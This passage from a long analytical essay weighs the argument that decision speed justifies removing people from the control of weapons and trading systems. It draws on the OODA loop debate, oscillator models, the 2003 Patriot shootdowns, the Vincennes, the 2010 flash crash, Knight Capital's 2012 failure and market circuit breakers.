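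Knowing what the Germans believed still doesn't establish how much the deception mattered. Kummer sees little evidence that it meaningfully affected German deployments. He thinks Hitler's bizarre command structure helped the Allies more. Hitler heard the news at around noon on the day of the landing and released the tanks some time that afternoon. Kummer says we can only guess what difference a release at noon would have made. Both explanations involve a delay, caused either by false beliefs or by a command system in which one man had to approve the move. The second explanation gives more support to people who want fewer approvals.

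Some of Boyd's defenders avoid the problem by claiming less for the theory. Johnson (2022), in *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines*, reports the criticism that the loop struggles to meet social-science standards of falsifiability and empirical support, and the reply that Boyd never meant it as a rigorously tested model and that it is a helpful analogy for how commanders think. Rao, in *The Use and Misuse of the OODA Loop*, compares the loop to Freud's division of the mind into id, ego and superego, a perceptive description that people turned into a system before its empirical foundations were ready.

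An untestable analogy can still be useful, for instance as a reminder to commanders to check their assumptions. But it cannot support the first premise of the argument from speed, which is a claim about who wins. Anyone who uses that premise to justify removing a person from a weapon or trading system needs a version that could turn out to be false.

Simpson, El Sawah and colleagues (2021) give a testable version of the claim in *Agile, Antifragile, Artificial–Intelligence–Enabled Command and Control*. They read Boyd as saying that the opponent who loops faster will win if all else is equal. Researchers could test this by having evenly matched teams play a war game and delaying the orders of one randomly chosen team by a fixed time. If the delayed teams won half their games, the claim would fail for that game at that delay. I expect the claim to pass in many games, but the results would be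 weak evidence about the effect of replacing a person with software, because that changes the quality of the decisions as well as their speed.

### Brehmer's delays

The Swedish psychologist Berndt Brehmer tried to make Boyd's loop more precise. According to Simpson and colleagues, he objected that it overemphasizes speed because it doesn't specify the commander's overall concept, planning, the criteria for stopping, or delays in the system. His dynamic OODA loop, or DOODA loop, makes each of these explicit so that commanders and their staff can see what they need to improve.

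Delays matter because a commander who decides faster does not necessarily see results faster. Suppose an order for reinforcements takes four hours to affect the battle and another two to show up in reports. A commander who reviews the position every hour will make five more decisions before the first report of the order's effect arrives. If nothing seems to have changed at each review, the commander may order reinforcements every time, so that six lots arrive where one would have been enough. Reviewing every ten minutes would make this worse unless the commander kept track of orders that had not yet taken effect.

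Faster reports would help more here than faster decisions, just as a better alarm helped the team with the faulty payment system. An organisation can measure the delays in its orders and reports before anyone knows who has won, which is clearly better than relying on circular reasoning.

Criteria for stopping also matter, because the loop has no exit. A staff that follows it literally will always be looking for the next action, and going faster without a stopping rule only brings the next attack sooner. Simpson and colleagues stress that command also involves knowing when to move from battle to other kinds of operation, and whether fighting is a proportionate response in the first place.

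With Brehmer's additions, an organisation knows where to look for delays. The additions alone do not predict which of two opponents will win, because that depends on how each side's actions affect the other.

### Competing cycles as oscillators

Alexander Kalloniatis, Mathew Zuparic and colleagues, defence scientists in Australia, have modelled that interaction mathematically. They start from the Kuramoto model, which physicists use to study how repeating events, such as the flashes of fireflies, synchronise. They represent each decision maker as a clock hand that goes round once per decision cycle. The hand's angle, called the phase, shows the person's position in the cycle.

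For two opposed networks, Blue and Red, a model of this kind gives each member *i* of Blue the equation

dβᵢ/dt = ωᵢ − σ Σⱼ Bᵢⱼ sin(βᵢ − βⱼ) − ζ Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ sin(βᵢ − ρⱼ − φ)

The left-hand side is the speed at which member *i* moves through the cycle. On the right, ωᵢ is that member's speed if left alone. In the next term, βᵢ − βⱼ is the gap between two members of Blue, Bᵢⱼ is 1 if they are in contact and 0 if not, and σ is how strongly they adjust to each other. This term slows a member who is ahead of colleagues and speeds up one who is behind. In the last term, ρⱼ is the phase of a member of Red, Aᵢⱼ shows whom Blue can observe or engage, and ζ is how strongly Blue reacts. The angle φ is the lead Blue wants over Red. Red's members have equations of the same form, with their own values.

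To see when the faster side loses, suppose that each side is so well coordinated that it moves as one. Let *L* be Blue's lead over Red, and *m* the amount by which Blue's natural speed exceeds Red's. Blue reacts with strength *b* and wants a lead of φ, while Red reacts with strength *r* and wants a lead of ψ. Subtracting Red's equation from Blue's gives

dL/dt = m − b sin(L − φ) − r sin(L + ψ)

If the two sides start level, *L* is zero and its rate of change is m + b sin φ − r sin ψ. Blue therefore falls behind, despite being naturally faster, if

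r sin ψ > m + b sin φ

To get ahead, Red's effort has to exceed Blue's effort and Blue's natural speed advantage combined. Suppose both want to lead by a quarter of a cycle, or 90 degrees, so that both sines equal 1. Blue has a speed advantage of 1 and reacts with strength 1, while Red reacts with strength 3. Since 3 is greater than 1 + 1, Red moves ahead and settles at a lead of 60 degrees, a sixth of a cycle. Both sides then complete cycles at the same rate.

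This is close to what Spinney means by controlling the pace, but with numbers that a researcher must fix in advance. Raw speed still has value. If Blue's speed advantage rises above 2 in the same example, Red can no longer hold it, and Blue keeps pulling further ahead. An advocate of faster machines could reasonably say that this is their goal.

The middle term of the full equation allows for another kind of failure. Suppose Blue consists of two units, and software makes one of them much faster. If we ignore Red, the two units can settle into a common rhythm only if their natural speeds differ by no more than 2σ. Beyond that, the fast unit keeps running ahead of the slow one. An air force might find targets in seconds while its lawyers, supply officers and allies still need hours. It would be faster on average but would no longer act as one force.

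In these models, being ahead in the cycle counts as an advantage in itself, and the equation does not distinguish a good decision from a bad one. The models also assume that a real staff has a position in a cycle, which Storr denies. To apply them, somebody would have to estimate σ and ζ from records of how people react to colleagues and opponents. Until then, they show that a naturally slower side can consistently stay ahead, but not how often that happens in war.

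### Which steps software speeds up

Software's speed is most obvious in observing, deciding and acting, so the dispute is about orientation. If Boyd was right that orientation shapes the other three steps, a mistake in orientation will spread quickly through a fast system.

Johnson argues that people cannot safely delegate it. Machine-learning systems find patterns in past data, and their predictions tend to get worse where data is sparse or an enemy has tampered with it. Wars rarely repeat themselves, and there is very little data on nuclear war. People faced with something new can look for the best explanation, draw on experience and change their approach. He adds that there is no clean line between a machine's prediction and a person's judgment, since a system that selects what its commander sees has already influenced the decision. He also doubts that armies can solve the problem by limiting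 AI to small tactical matters, because tactical actions often have strategic consequences. More use of AI would therefore make human involvement more important.

The best reply to Johnson is that he compares machines with people at their best. He admits that human decisions are far from perfect, and Boyd's followers have described at length how people go wrong. Spinney uses "incestuous amplification" to describe what happens when people's beliefs determine what they observe, so that each new observation confirms the beliefs. The German command relied on human judgment in 1944 and still expected the main Allied landing near Calais. The relevant comparison is between how often a particular system misreads a particular kind of situation and how often the people who would otherwise do the job misread it. Johnson's examples of AI include programs that play StarCraft and fly simulated dogfights,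 and he published in July 2022, before general-purpose language models came into wide use. His contrast between narrow pattern-matching and human reasoning fits those programs better than it fits later systems that can discuss unfamiliar problems.

This reply does not answer all of Johnson's argument. He asks which interests are worth soldiers' lives, and when a state should seek peace instead of escalating. More accurate predictions would inform these choices but not settle them, because they are choices about what to value. That is a good reason for people to set a system's aims and limits, but showing that a person must approve each action takes a further argument. Johnson's best one is that small actions can have large consequences. This is a strong reason to require approval for a strike near a border, but a weak one for rerouting a supply truck.

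Daniels (2021), in *Speeding Up the OODA Loop with AI*, argues instead that the loop encourages armies to judge AI by its speed and overlook the quality and timing of its decisions. He lists weaknesses that measuring speed would not reveal, including poor training data, image recognition that fails outside certain conditions, and systems whose choices nobody can explain. He also cites a 2020 war game by the research organisation RAND, in which machine speeds led to quicker escalation and machines were poor at responding to signals of restraint as people might. One war game is weak evidence, since the result depends heavily on its scenario and on what the players assumed the machines would do.

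Some of the technical weaknesses on his list date from 2021, and armies would have to check them again for any current system. A supporter of faster AI can also reply that faster decisions need not be worse. If software cuts the time to find a target from ten minutes to one, the commander can spend the other nine checking the target. And when an attack leaves only seconds to respond, even a perfect decision is useless if it comes too late.

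That is a good reply to anyone who regards speed as a distraction, but it depends on the commander using the saved time for checking. An army that believes the faster side always wins will be tempted to use that time on more targets instead.

Daniels's central point does not depend on how good AI was in 2021. Suppose a person takes a minute to decide and is wrong 5 per cent of the time, while a program takes a second and is wrong 20 per cent of the time. The program is sixty times faster, but whether it is better depends on how much harm delay does compared with mistakes. If we assume that all mistakes do equal harm, the program is worth using only where the minute's delay does more than 15 per cent as much harm as a mistake. The delay easily does that much harm if it lets a missile destroy the whole battery, but probably not if the target is a building that will still be there tomorrow.

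## Patriot missile batteries in 2003: crews with seconds to overrule a computer

For the crew of a missile battery under attack, a minute's delay can be fatal. The Patriot is an American air defence system, in service since 1984, that fires missiles at aircraft and at other missiles. During the invasion of Iraq in March and April 2003, Patriot batteries engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and none of those missiles caused damage. The batteries also shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing the three people aboard. Both times, people at the controls could have prevented the launch.

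### From radar track to launch

A battery has a radar, several missile launchers and a control station for the crew. The radar detects and tracks an object, and a computer classifies it by its flight path and other characteristics. The computer may classify it as an aircraft, a ballistic missile or an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar transmissions and so flies straight at the battery. The system also sends a coded radio signal, and equipment on friendly aircraft should reply automatically. This exchange, called identification friend or foe (IFF), can confirm a friend but not an enemy, because a friendly aircraft whose equipment has failed sends no reply, just like a missile.

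*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) presents the whole engagement process as an OODA loop. Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, began working on Patriot in the late 1970s. Once the radar has detected and classified an object, the crew adds any outside information, checks the track against the rules of engagement and decides whether to fire. In semi-automatic mode, the system cannot fire until an operator authorises it, so the crew is in the loop. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it, so the crew is on the loop. An operator can also abort the missile in flight.

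The engineers adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s system meant to destroy nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where there are far more friendly aircraft to mistake for targets. Hawley's early studies suggested that the computer's rules handled unusual or ambiguous situations too unreliably for use against aircraft. The Army's first guidance told crews not to use automatic mode. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, when crews used it against Iraqi Scud missiles and the Army was very pleased with the results.

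### Why missile defence needs speed

Hawley has become less optimistic about automation over the years, but he accepts that engaging a ballistic missile is too complex and too quick for people to take a direct part. The problem is worse when many missiles arrive together. If ten arrive within a minute and a Patriot crew needs 20 seconds to check each one, it can check only three. In such an attack, a crew that trusts the computer too little is also dangerous.

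The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US Secretary of Defense, judged Patriot's missile defence in Iraq a substantial success. It counted eight of the nine interceptions as certain and the ninth as probable. Arms Control Today's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited* quotes a military spokesperson as saying that the batteries did not fire at six other Iraqi missiles because of where they were going to land.

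In 30 days, coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties while about 60 Patriot units watched the skies. The batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. Hawley counts only 11 engagements in total, so 18 per cent of them hit friendly aircraft. The error rate looks far lower when measured against sorties, at one shootdown for every 20,500.

Both figures describe the same system, but the first could easily mislead a crew. An operator who has watched the computer classify thousands of friendly aircraft correctly has good reason to think it accurate. That experience is a poor guide to how often its missile warnings are right, because real missiles were so rare. There were about 4,600 sorties for each missile the batteries engaged. If the computer had mistaken one sortie in 4,600 for a missile, half of its missile warnings would have been false.

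### The Tornado

At 2.48 a.m. local time on 23 March, a Royal Air Force Tornado returning from Iraq had just begun its descent towards its base in Kuwait. A Patriot crew's screen showed a symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming directly at them. According to the Ministry of Defence's summary of the British inquiry, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the crew had about one minute to decide whether to engage.

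They could check very little in that time. The battery sent an encrypted IFF signal and received no reply, because the Tornado's equipment had a fault. The inquiry thought the most likely cause was a power failure, which might not have shown up in the cockpit. The battery could not try the simpler, unencrypted code that all coalition aircraft used, because nobody had loaded it (though a power failure might have prevented that reply too). The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach battalion headquarters only by radio relay through a neighbouring battery. The crew fired, and the missile killed the pilot and navigator instantly.

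The crew had followed the rules for self-defence. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that American investigators agreed and found no negligence. But the Ministry of Defence also criticised the rules and the training, which had taught crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. If the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

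A slower decision would probably have saved two lives, which counts against the argument from speed. That doesn't mean the crew should have waited, because a real anti-radiation missile might have killed them first. Taking the crew out of the loop would not have helped either, because the computer had already classified the Tornado as a missile and in automatic mode would have fired too, perhaps sooner. A second operator at the same console would have seen the same symbol and the same lack of a reply. Someone at headquarters with a wider view of the airspace might have recognised the aircraft, if the crew could have reached that person within the minute.

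The computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were very broad because they covered weapons from all over the world. The inquiry's most useful suggestion was that they should have been much tighter and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have. People could have made that change weeks before the war, so it would not have slowed the crews' decisions.

### A second look, and the F/A-18

By Hawley's account, after the Tornado was shot down, commanders ordered batteries to keep their launchers on standby. The computer could stay in automatic mode, but it could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready. Commanders apparently wanted a person to take a second look at each target before the system engaged it.

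On 2 April, Lieutenant Nathan White was flying a US Navy F/A-18 near Karbala in central Iraq. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) summarises the findings of US Central Command, which ran the war. One Patriot battery mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile and told its command centre, which also classified the jet as a missile. Seconds later, another battery detected the jet, made the same mistake and concluded that it was itself the target. Each report made the others more believable. The centre then ordered the launch of two missiles, and White was killed.

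Hawley describes the last step differently. The tactical director at the command centre gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only that the batteries should prepare. But they were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The director either did not know this would happen or forgot it under pressure. In Hawley's account there was no missile, only a false track caused by electromagnetic interference. The interceptor's seeker searched for the missile and found White's aircraft instead.

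If Hawley is right, the new safeguard, which gave someone a chance to prevent a launch, failed because the action that launched the missile looked like a preparation for launching. A separate command to fire would have prevented this accident unless the director had decided to give it. In a fast attack, though, that command would have taken seconds that the battery might not have had.

If Central Command is right and the director meant to fire, requiring another approval would probably have made no difference. The centre already had reports from two batteries, and another officer reading them would have had every reason to agree. The matching reports may have been much weaker evidence than they seemed, however. Ding (2024) explains in *Machine Failing* that Patriot radars working close together and following the same aircraft could produce false missile tracks, or "ghost tracks", so one source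 of interference could have caused false tracks at both batteries.

The standby order was a response to the Tornado shootdown, in which an isolated crew had fired on its own judgment. When the F/A-18 was shot down, however, the batteries were in contact with each other and with the centre, which helped the mistake spread.

The Air Force, which controlled Patriot operations, then went much further and barred the batteries from firing, even in self-defence, unless it specifically approved the shot. This would very likely have prevented the Tornado accident, because the crew had no quick way to get approval. It would also have left them defenceless against a real missile. Hawley says there is often too little time to request approval when a ballistic missile is coming, so the order in effect took Patriot out of the war. No more ballistic missiles came, so the order was never tested against one.

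### Automation bias and loss of vigilance

In 2004, Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence centre, asked the Army Research Laboratory to investigate the accidents. He described the crews' work as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". People are bad at watching for something that almost never happens. Their attention drifts, and the longer a machine works well, the less reason they see to check it. They also get less practice at the job themselves, so they are slower when they have to take over.

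Vane was equally worried that crews trusted the computer absolutely. In *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (MANPRINT is the Army's programme for designing equipment around its users), Hawley (2007) treats this trust as automation bias, but he puts much of the blame on the system's developers and the Army. Tests before the war had shown that the computer sometimes misclassified tracks, yet the developers had not fully fixed the problem and the Army had not taught its crews about it. Training consisted largely of rote drills, and the Army put inexperienced people into key positions. The Army's own investigators concluded that crews with so little training should not have been operating such a deadly weapon.

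Hawley's team inferred the causes of the accidents from official investigations, interviews and observations of training. It did not compare these crews with better-trained ones in the same situation, so it could not measure how much automation bias contributed. Hawley's case is stronger than most explanations after the fact because he had warned the Army about automatic mode in an unpublished 1992 paper. But he admits that his field is much better at predicting which kinds of mistake will happen than when or how often.

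There is little sign that boredom caused either accident, since both crews noticed the track and responded to it. It is also not obvious that the crew that shot down the Tornado accepted the computer's answer without checking, because they had the IFF result, which pointed the same way. Better training might have made them more suspicious of a false alarm, but it could not have given them the missing radio link. Automation bias is a good explanation when a person ignores contrary evidence, but a weaker one when almost all of the person's evidence comes from the machine.

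An episode in another command post suggests that outside information might help crews. The Register (2004) quotes a witness who saw officers staring at their screens when a technician from Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, ran in shouting at them not to shoot. Patriot had been showing missiles that did not exist and mistaking friendly aircraft for missiles. This is one person's recollection, but the technician presumably knew something the officers did not.

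The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more control, which it said would require new displays, software and training. It thought Patriot's largely automatic procedures suited a heavy missile attack but were a poor match for a war with thousands of friendly flights for every missile. This is a sensible reading, although commanders could not have known beforehand that so few missiles would come. The board also wanted better IFF and better links between air defence systems. Without these, crews given more control would have more responsibility but not much more information to base a decision on.

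Hawley is even more doubtful about nominal human control. The Pentagon required "positive human control" of such systems but never clearly defined it, and in his experience it could mean little more than having someone at the controls. He concludes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated, whichever mode it is in.

### How long people take to resume control

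Driving experiments measure much better how long people need to take over from a machine. Typically, a volunteer, often distracted by a phone or some other task, sits in a simulator while the car drives itself. The car then meets a situation it cannot handle, usually warning the driver, and the researchers time how long the driver takes to intervene, for instance by braking or steering. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of Take-Over Time from Automated Driving*, combined 129 such studies.

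The average take-over time was about 2.7 seconds. Averages for different experimental conditions ranged from less than a second to nearly 20 seconds, with a standard deviation of roughly 1.5 seconds. Drivers took longer when they were holding a device or looking at another task, and when the warning was only visual or there was none. They were quicker in urgent situations and when they had already been through a take-over in the experiment. These group averages don't show how long the slowest drivers took, which matters most when deciding how much warning a car should give.

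A minute looks generous next to these figures because the experiments time only the driver's first response. Someone can grab a steering wheel in two seconds without knowing whether there is a lorry in the next lane. The driver can look out of the window to check, but a Patriot crew has to work out from a screen whether the object is really a missile, and a minute gave the crew enough time to react but not to understand what was happening.

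People can also be slow to understand a plain warning. On 22 December 2024, the US Navy cruiser *Gettysburg* shot down an American F/A-18 after a period of frequent missile and drone attacks by the Houthis, an armed movement in Yemen. Another of the cruiser's missiles came close to hitting a second jet, according to Task & Purpose. A voice on the radio said "Stop shooting at us", according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos*, and word spread on the American side that this might be friendly fire. Yet the battle watch captain gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes after the first report of the engagement. Saying "cease fire" takes a few seconds, so people must have spent nearly all of that time working out what was happening or deciding what to do.

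### The *Vincennes*

On 3 July 1988, the American warship *Vincennes* was in the Strait of Hormuz, investigating reports that Iranian speedboats were attacking merchant ships. Its crew mistook an Iranian airliner for an F-14 fighter and shot it down with two missiles, killing all 290 people on board. According to Ding, four minutes passed between the aircraft's appearance on radar and the decision to fire, four times as long as the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had.

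The *Vincennes* carried Aegis, a combat system that could track and fire at targets largely automatically, but people decided to fire. The Navy's investigation found that Aegis had supplied accurate data. The data showed the aircraft climbing, as an airliner would after take-off, while the crew reported that it was descending towards the ship.

The investigators mainly blamed human error under stress. One theory was "scenario fulfillment", in which people who expect an attack misread the evidence to fit it. Ding finds the system's design more important. The display did not show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, so operators had to compare altitudes from different moments in their heads or on paper during a battle. Matt Jaffe, an engineer who had served in Vietnam on ships with earlier versions of the system, had asked for an indicator showing this in the 1970s and ended up screaming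 at his boss about it. The crew may also have mistaken the aircraft's decreasing distance for decreasing altitude.

A later reconstruction by a Navy captain, Kristen Ann Dotterway, offers another possibility. Aegis identified each aircraft by a track number. It may have given the airliner a new number without alerting anyone and assigned the old one to an American aircraft landing on a carrier. Anyone who then asked for the old number would have received accurate data about the American aircraft instead of the airliner.

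The designers were only partly at fault. Ding cites a *Newsweek* investigation in which a fellow officer said that the ship's tactical officer used his screen to hold sticky notes. But a better officer would have had the same display and would have found any mistake about the track number just as hard to spot.

Removing people looks more appealing here than in the Patriot cases, because the computer had the correct altitude and the crew did not. But altitude alone does not identify an airliner, and Aegis might still have fired, depending on the rules people had given it. If Dotterway is right, the computer also helped cause the confusion.

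Another officer who heard only that the aircraft was descending would probably have approved the shot too. Someone had time to check whether it was climbing by reading its altitude twice, ten seconds apart, and this would have caught a simple misreading of the screen. But if its track number had been reassigned to the landing aircraft, a careful officer who entered the old number would have seen the altitude fall and become more confident that the ship was under attack. To prevent that mistake, Aegis needed to alert the crew when it changed a track number.

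## The 2010 flash crash and Knight Capital: stopping trading programs

The crew of the *Vincennes* had about four minutes to make one decision. Trading programs can make hundreds of thousands of trades in that time, so nobody can approve them one by one. On 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged within minutes and began to recover after an automatic pause of five seconds. On 1 August 2012, a faulty program at the brokerage firm Knight Capital traded for about 45 minutes while staff looked for the cause, and the firm lost more than $460 million.

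### The afternoon of 6 May 2010

Prices had been falling all day, largely because of bad economic news from Europe. Two regulators investigated the plunge that followed: the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees American share trading, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees futures. Their report, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), traces the plunge to the E-Mini, a futures contract whose price follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies.

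At 2.32 p.m. in New York on 6 May, an investment firm started a program to sell 75,000 E-Minis, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect its other holdings against a fall. The firm set the program to sell at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time, and the sale took about 20 minutes. On one day in the previous 12 months, the firm had sold at least as many contracts using a mixture of manual trading and programs that took account of price, which had taken more than five hours.

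The first buyers included high-frequency traders, firms whose programs trade in fractions of a second and are designed to hold very little. At about 2.41 they began selling what they had bought, much of it to one another. This raised the trading volume, which determined how fast the selling program sold. If 10,000 contracts changed hands in one minute, the program's target for the next minute would be 900. If the fast traders pushed the volume up to 30,000, the target would be 2,700, even if nobody new wanted to buy.

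In the 14 seconds up to 2.45:27, high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts, about half of all those traded, but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. By then the E-Mini's price had fallen more than 5 per cent in four and a half minutes. Standing orders to buy had shrunk to about $58 million, less than 1 per cent of their level that morning.

At 2:45:28 p.m., the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, where the E-Mini trades, automatically paused trading. Its computers check for chains of stop orders, which are instructions to sell once the price falls to a chosen level. In a chain, each sale pushes the price down to the level that triggers the next. For five seconds, traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but the exchange matched none of them. When it resumed matching, the price steadied and then rose, although the large selling program kept running until about 2:51.

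### Why five seconds could matter

Drivers in the take-over experiments needed nearly three seconds just to brake or steer, so few people can have understood the market during the five-second pause. But at the pace of the previous 14 seconds, nearly 20,000 contracts would have traded in that time, and standing buy orders covered only about a thousand. The pause gave programs and a few alert traders time to add buy orders before more selling could use up the existing ones.

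CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange, said the pause let traders supply these orders, which led to the rally. The company had an interest in praising its own safeguard, but CFTC and SEC (2010), in slides for a joint meeting that month, also said the rebound began with the pause. The timing is strong evidence that the pause caused the rally, but it isn't proof, because such a steep fall might have attracted buyers anyway and there was no E-Mini market without a pause to compare it with.

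Individual shares took longer to recover. Many trading firms had set their programs to stop when prices moved too far, so that people could look at the market before continuing. This was sensible for each firm, but many of them stopped at once and withdrew their buy orders. Some of the remaining orders were one-cent placeholders that nobody had expected to be filled. Investors made more than 20,000 trades at prices at least 60 per cent away from those of a few minutes before, and the exchanges later cancelled them. Most prices were back to normal by 3 p.m.

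The exchanges also used different rules. The New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in the consulting firm Accenture at 2.46:10, but brokers' computers sent the orders elsewhere, and less than two minutes later, according to CME Group, the shares traded at one cent. E-Minis were already rising by then. The regulators did not consider these differences a dominant cause of the crash, but a limit is less effective if orders can go around it.

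### The dispute over causes

The regulators did not name the investment firm, but CNNMoney (2010) reported that many people had identified it as Waddell & Reed, an asset manager in Kansas. Waddell & Reed said it was one of perhaps 250 investors trading the contract that day and had not meant to disrupt the market.

CME Group defended the seller, pointing out that the firm accounted for less than 5 per cent of sales in the steepest three and a half minutes of the fall, and sold more than half its contracts while prices were rising. The second point is a good argument against blaming the whole fall on this program. The first is weaker, because total sales included contracts that fast traders were passing to one another. On the regulators' figures, the program sold about 35,000 contracts between 2.32 and 2.45, when investors who were reducing their holdings for longer than a few minutes sold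 a little over 80,000 more than they bought. By that measure, the program's share was more than 40 per cent.

In *Crash Cart*, a statement he made as a CFTC commissioner, Chilton (2010) concluded that there was "no one culprit" for the crash. In 2015, American prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, who traded from home in London, with placing large sell orders that he intended to cancel, and he pleaded guilty the following year. The prosecutors said his orders had contributed to the crash, but how much they contributed is still unclear.

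The pause worked without anyone having to establish why the price had fallen, because the fall itself triggered it. Regulators took nearly five months to publish their diagnosis of the crash.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight handled about a tenth of trading in shares listed on American exchanges. One of its systems split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the market. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement in which the firm neither admitted nor denied most of the findings, describes how this system failed.

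Knight wrote new code to join a New York Stock Exchange programme that began on 1 August 2012. The code was meant to replace an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never removed. The new code reused a yes-or-no setting in each order, called a flag, that had once switched Power Peg on. Power Peg used to count the shares it had bought or sold and stop when the customer's order was complete. In 2005, programmers moved this counter elsewhere in the system, and nobody tested whether Power Peg still worked.

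From 27 July, a technician copied the new code to seven of the system's eight servers and missed the last one. No second person checked the work. At about 8.01 on 1 August, an internal system began sending emails that mentioned the error "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 of them before the market opened at 9.30. Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and its staff generally did not read them.

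After the market opened, the seven updated servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth, the flag switched on Power Peg, which kept sending orders because it could no longer detect when a customer's order was complete. From 212 customer orders, Knight made more than four million trades in 154 stocks, an average of about 1,500 a second. If each trade took ten seconds to review, the firm would have needed about 15,000 reviewers to keep up.

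The staff then removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, a reasonable step because undoing the latest change often fixes a new fault. But Power Peg was still on those servers, and without the new code the flag switched it on there too. By the time Knight stopped the orders, it had bought about $3.5 billion of some shares and owed about $3.15 billion of others that it had sold without owning. Closing these positions nearly bankrupted the firm, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013).

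### Where the time went

The SEC's findings give a good idea of where the delay occurred, although the SEC did not separately time detection, diagnosis, decision and the stop itself.

Knight missed its best chance to detect the problem, in emails that began arriving 89 minutes before the market opened. Once trading began, senior staff fairly quickly saw a large position building up in an account for trades that the system could not match to an unfilled order. The monitoring screen did not help them much, because it gave no automatic alerts, did not display the account's limit and fell behind when trading was heavy.

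Diagnosing the problem was much harder because the account held positions from several sources, and staff could not quickly tell where the new ones came from. The emails named the faulty function, but nobody used them to find it, even after the market opened.

Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system, and its staff tried to repair this one while it was still trading. Their attempt to remove the fault spread it to more servers. Staff had noticed the position early, so they probably spent most of the 45 minutes on diagnosis and failed repairs.

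Knight's staff did not have to understand Power Peg to disconnect the system. But disconnecting it would also have stopped genuine orders, which presumably made up most of its traffic, and the system carried about 1 per cent of all American share trading. Staff who thought a repair was a minute away might reasonably have hesitated, although the firm was losing an average of $10.2 million a minute.

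If Knight's system had stopped automatically after losing $10 million, the firm would have saved some $450 million. At the average rate of loss, it would have reached that limit in about a minute. But a program needs reliable prices to measure losses, and Knight's own trades were moving prices. A limit on the size of the position would have been simpler. Knight's unwanted positions grew by an average of $148 million a minute to about $6.65 billion, and the firm eventually lost about seven cents for each dollar in them.

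| Automatic limit on the position | Time to reach it | Estimated loss |
|---|---|---|
| $2 million | 0.8 seconds | $140,000 |
| $100 million | 41 seconds | $7 million |
| $500 million | 3 minutes 23 seconds | $35 million |
| None | about 45 minutes | $460 million |

These estimates assume that the position grew steadily and that every dollar of it lost the same amount. A real system would have gone somewhat over the limit, because orders already in the market could still have gone through. Even so, a very generous limit of $100 million would probably have prevented more than 95 per cent of the loss.

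Knight had set a $2 million limit on this account but had not connected it to anything that could stop an order. The firm was capable of building an automatic stop, since another of its trading groups had programs that shut down when their losses passed a limit. Although people at Knight could not have checked 1,500 trades a second, they could have connected the limit months earlier.

### Price bands, halts and checks before a trade

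After the flash crash, regulators and exchanges introduced limits at several points between a trading program and the market. The SEC's market access rule, adopted in November 2010, requires brokers to check orders before they reach an exchange. Their controls must block orders that look erroneous or duplicated, or that would take a customer or the firm past a preset credit or capital limit.

A legal duty to have limits prevents little if a firm can satisfy itself on paper that it complies. The rule was already in force when Knight failed, and Knight's compliance department had reviewed the firm's controls and concluded that they met it, without considering that the system sending the orders might malfunction. The firm had also lost nearly $7.5 million in October 2011, when one of its desks mistakenly traded on test data, and had fixed only that problem. Knight paid $12 million in what the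 SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule.

Futures exchanges make similar checks. Futures Fundamentals' *Market Protections of an Electronic Trade* lists maximum order sizes, credit limits, rejection of orders far from the market price, and automatic pauses when prices move too far too quickly. In December 2018, CME used several ten-second pauses as American share futures fell. During each pause, CME accepted orders that named a price but rejected orders to trade immediately at any available price, according to investingLive's *CME says it intervened to prevent 'even harder' falls on equity futures* (2018).

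Exchanges first halted trading in individual stocks after large price movements. They later replaced those halts with Limit Up-Limit Down, which the SEC approved as a trial in 2012 and made permanent in 2019. It sets a price band around each share's average price over the previous five minutes. For most large companies the band is 5 per cent either way, so a share with an average price of $25 can trade only between $23.75 and $26.25.

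If the lowest price at which anyone offers to sell falls to the bottom of the band, a 15-second limit state begins. Trading then pauses for five minutes unless somebody accepts or withdraws the offer within those 15 seconds. The same happens if the highest price at which anyone offers to buy rises to the top of the band. Programs have a chance to resolve the problem during the limit state, and the five-minute pause gives people time to look at it.

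Other circuit breakers apply to the whole market. *ASAS-BridgeAMM* (2026), a design for a cryptocurrency exchange that borrows the idea, traces them to the 1987 crash and lists their current triggers as falls of 7, 13 and 20 per cent in a day.

### The halts of 24 August 2015

On the morning of 24 August 2015, American shares opened sharply lower after falls around the world. The bands halted trading 1,278 times, according to the SEC count given in InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*, but the market-wide breaker was not triggered. Of those halts, 1,058 affected just 327 exchange-traded products. Most such products are funds that trade like shares and whose price should follow the value of what they hold. Four out of five had no halts, but the affected ones averaged more than three each, so a five-minute pause evidently often failed to produce a price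 that would last.

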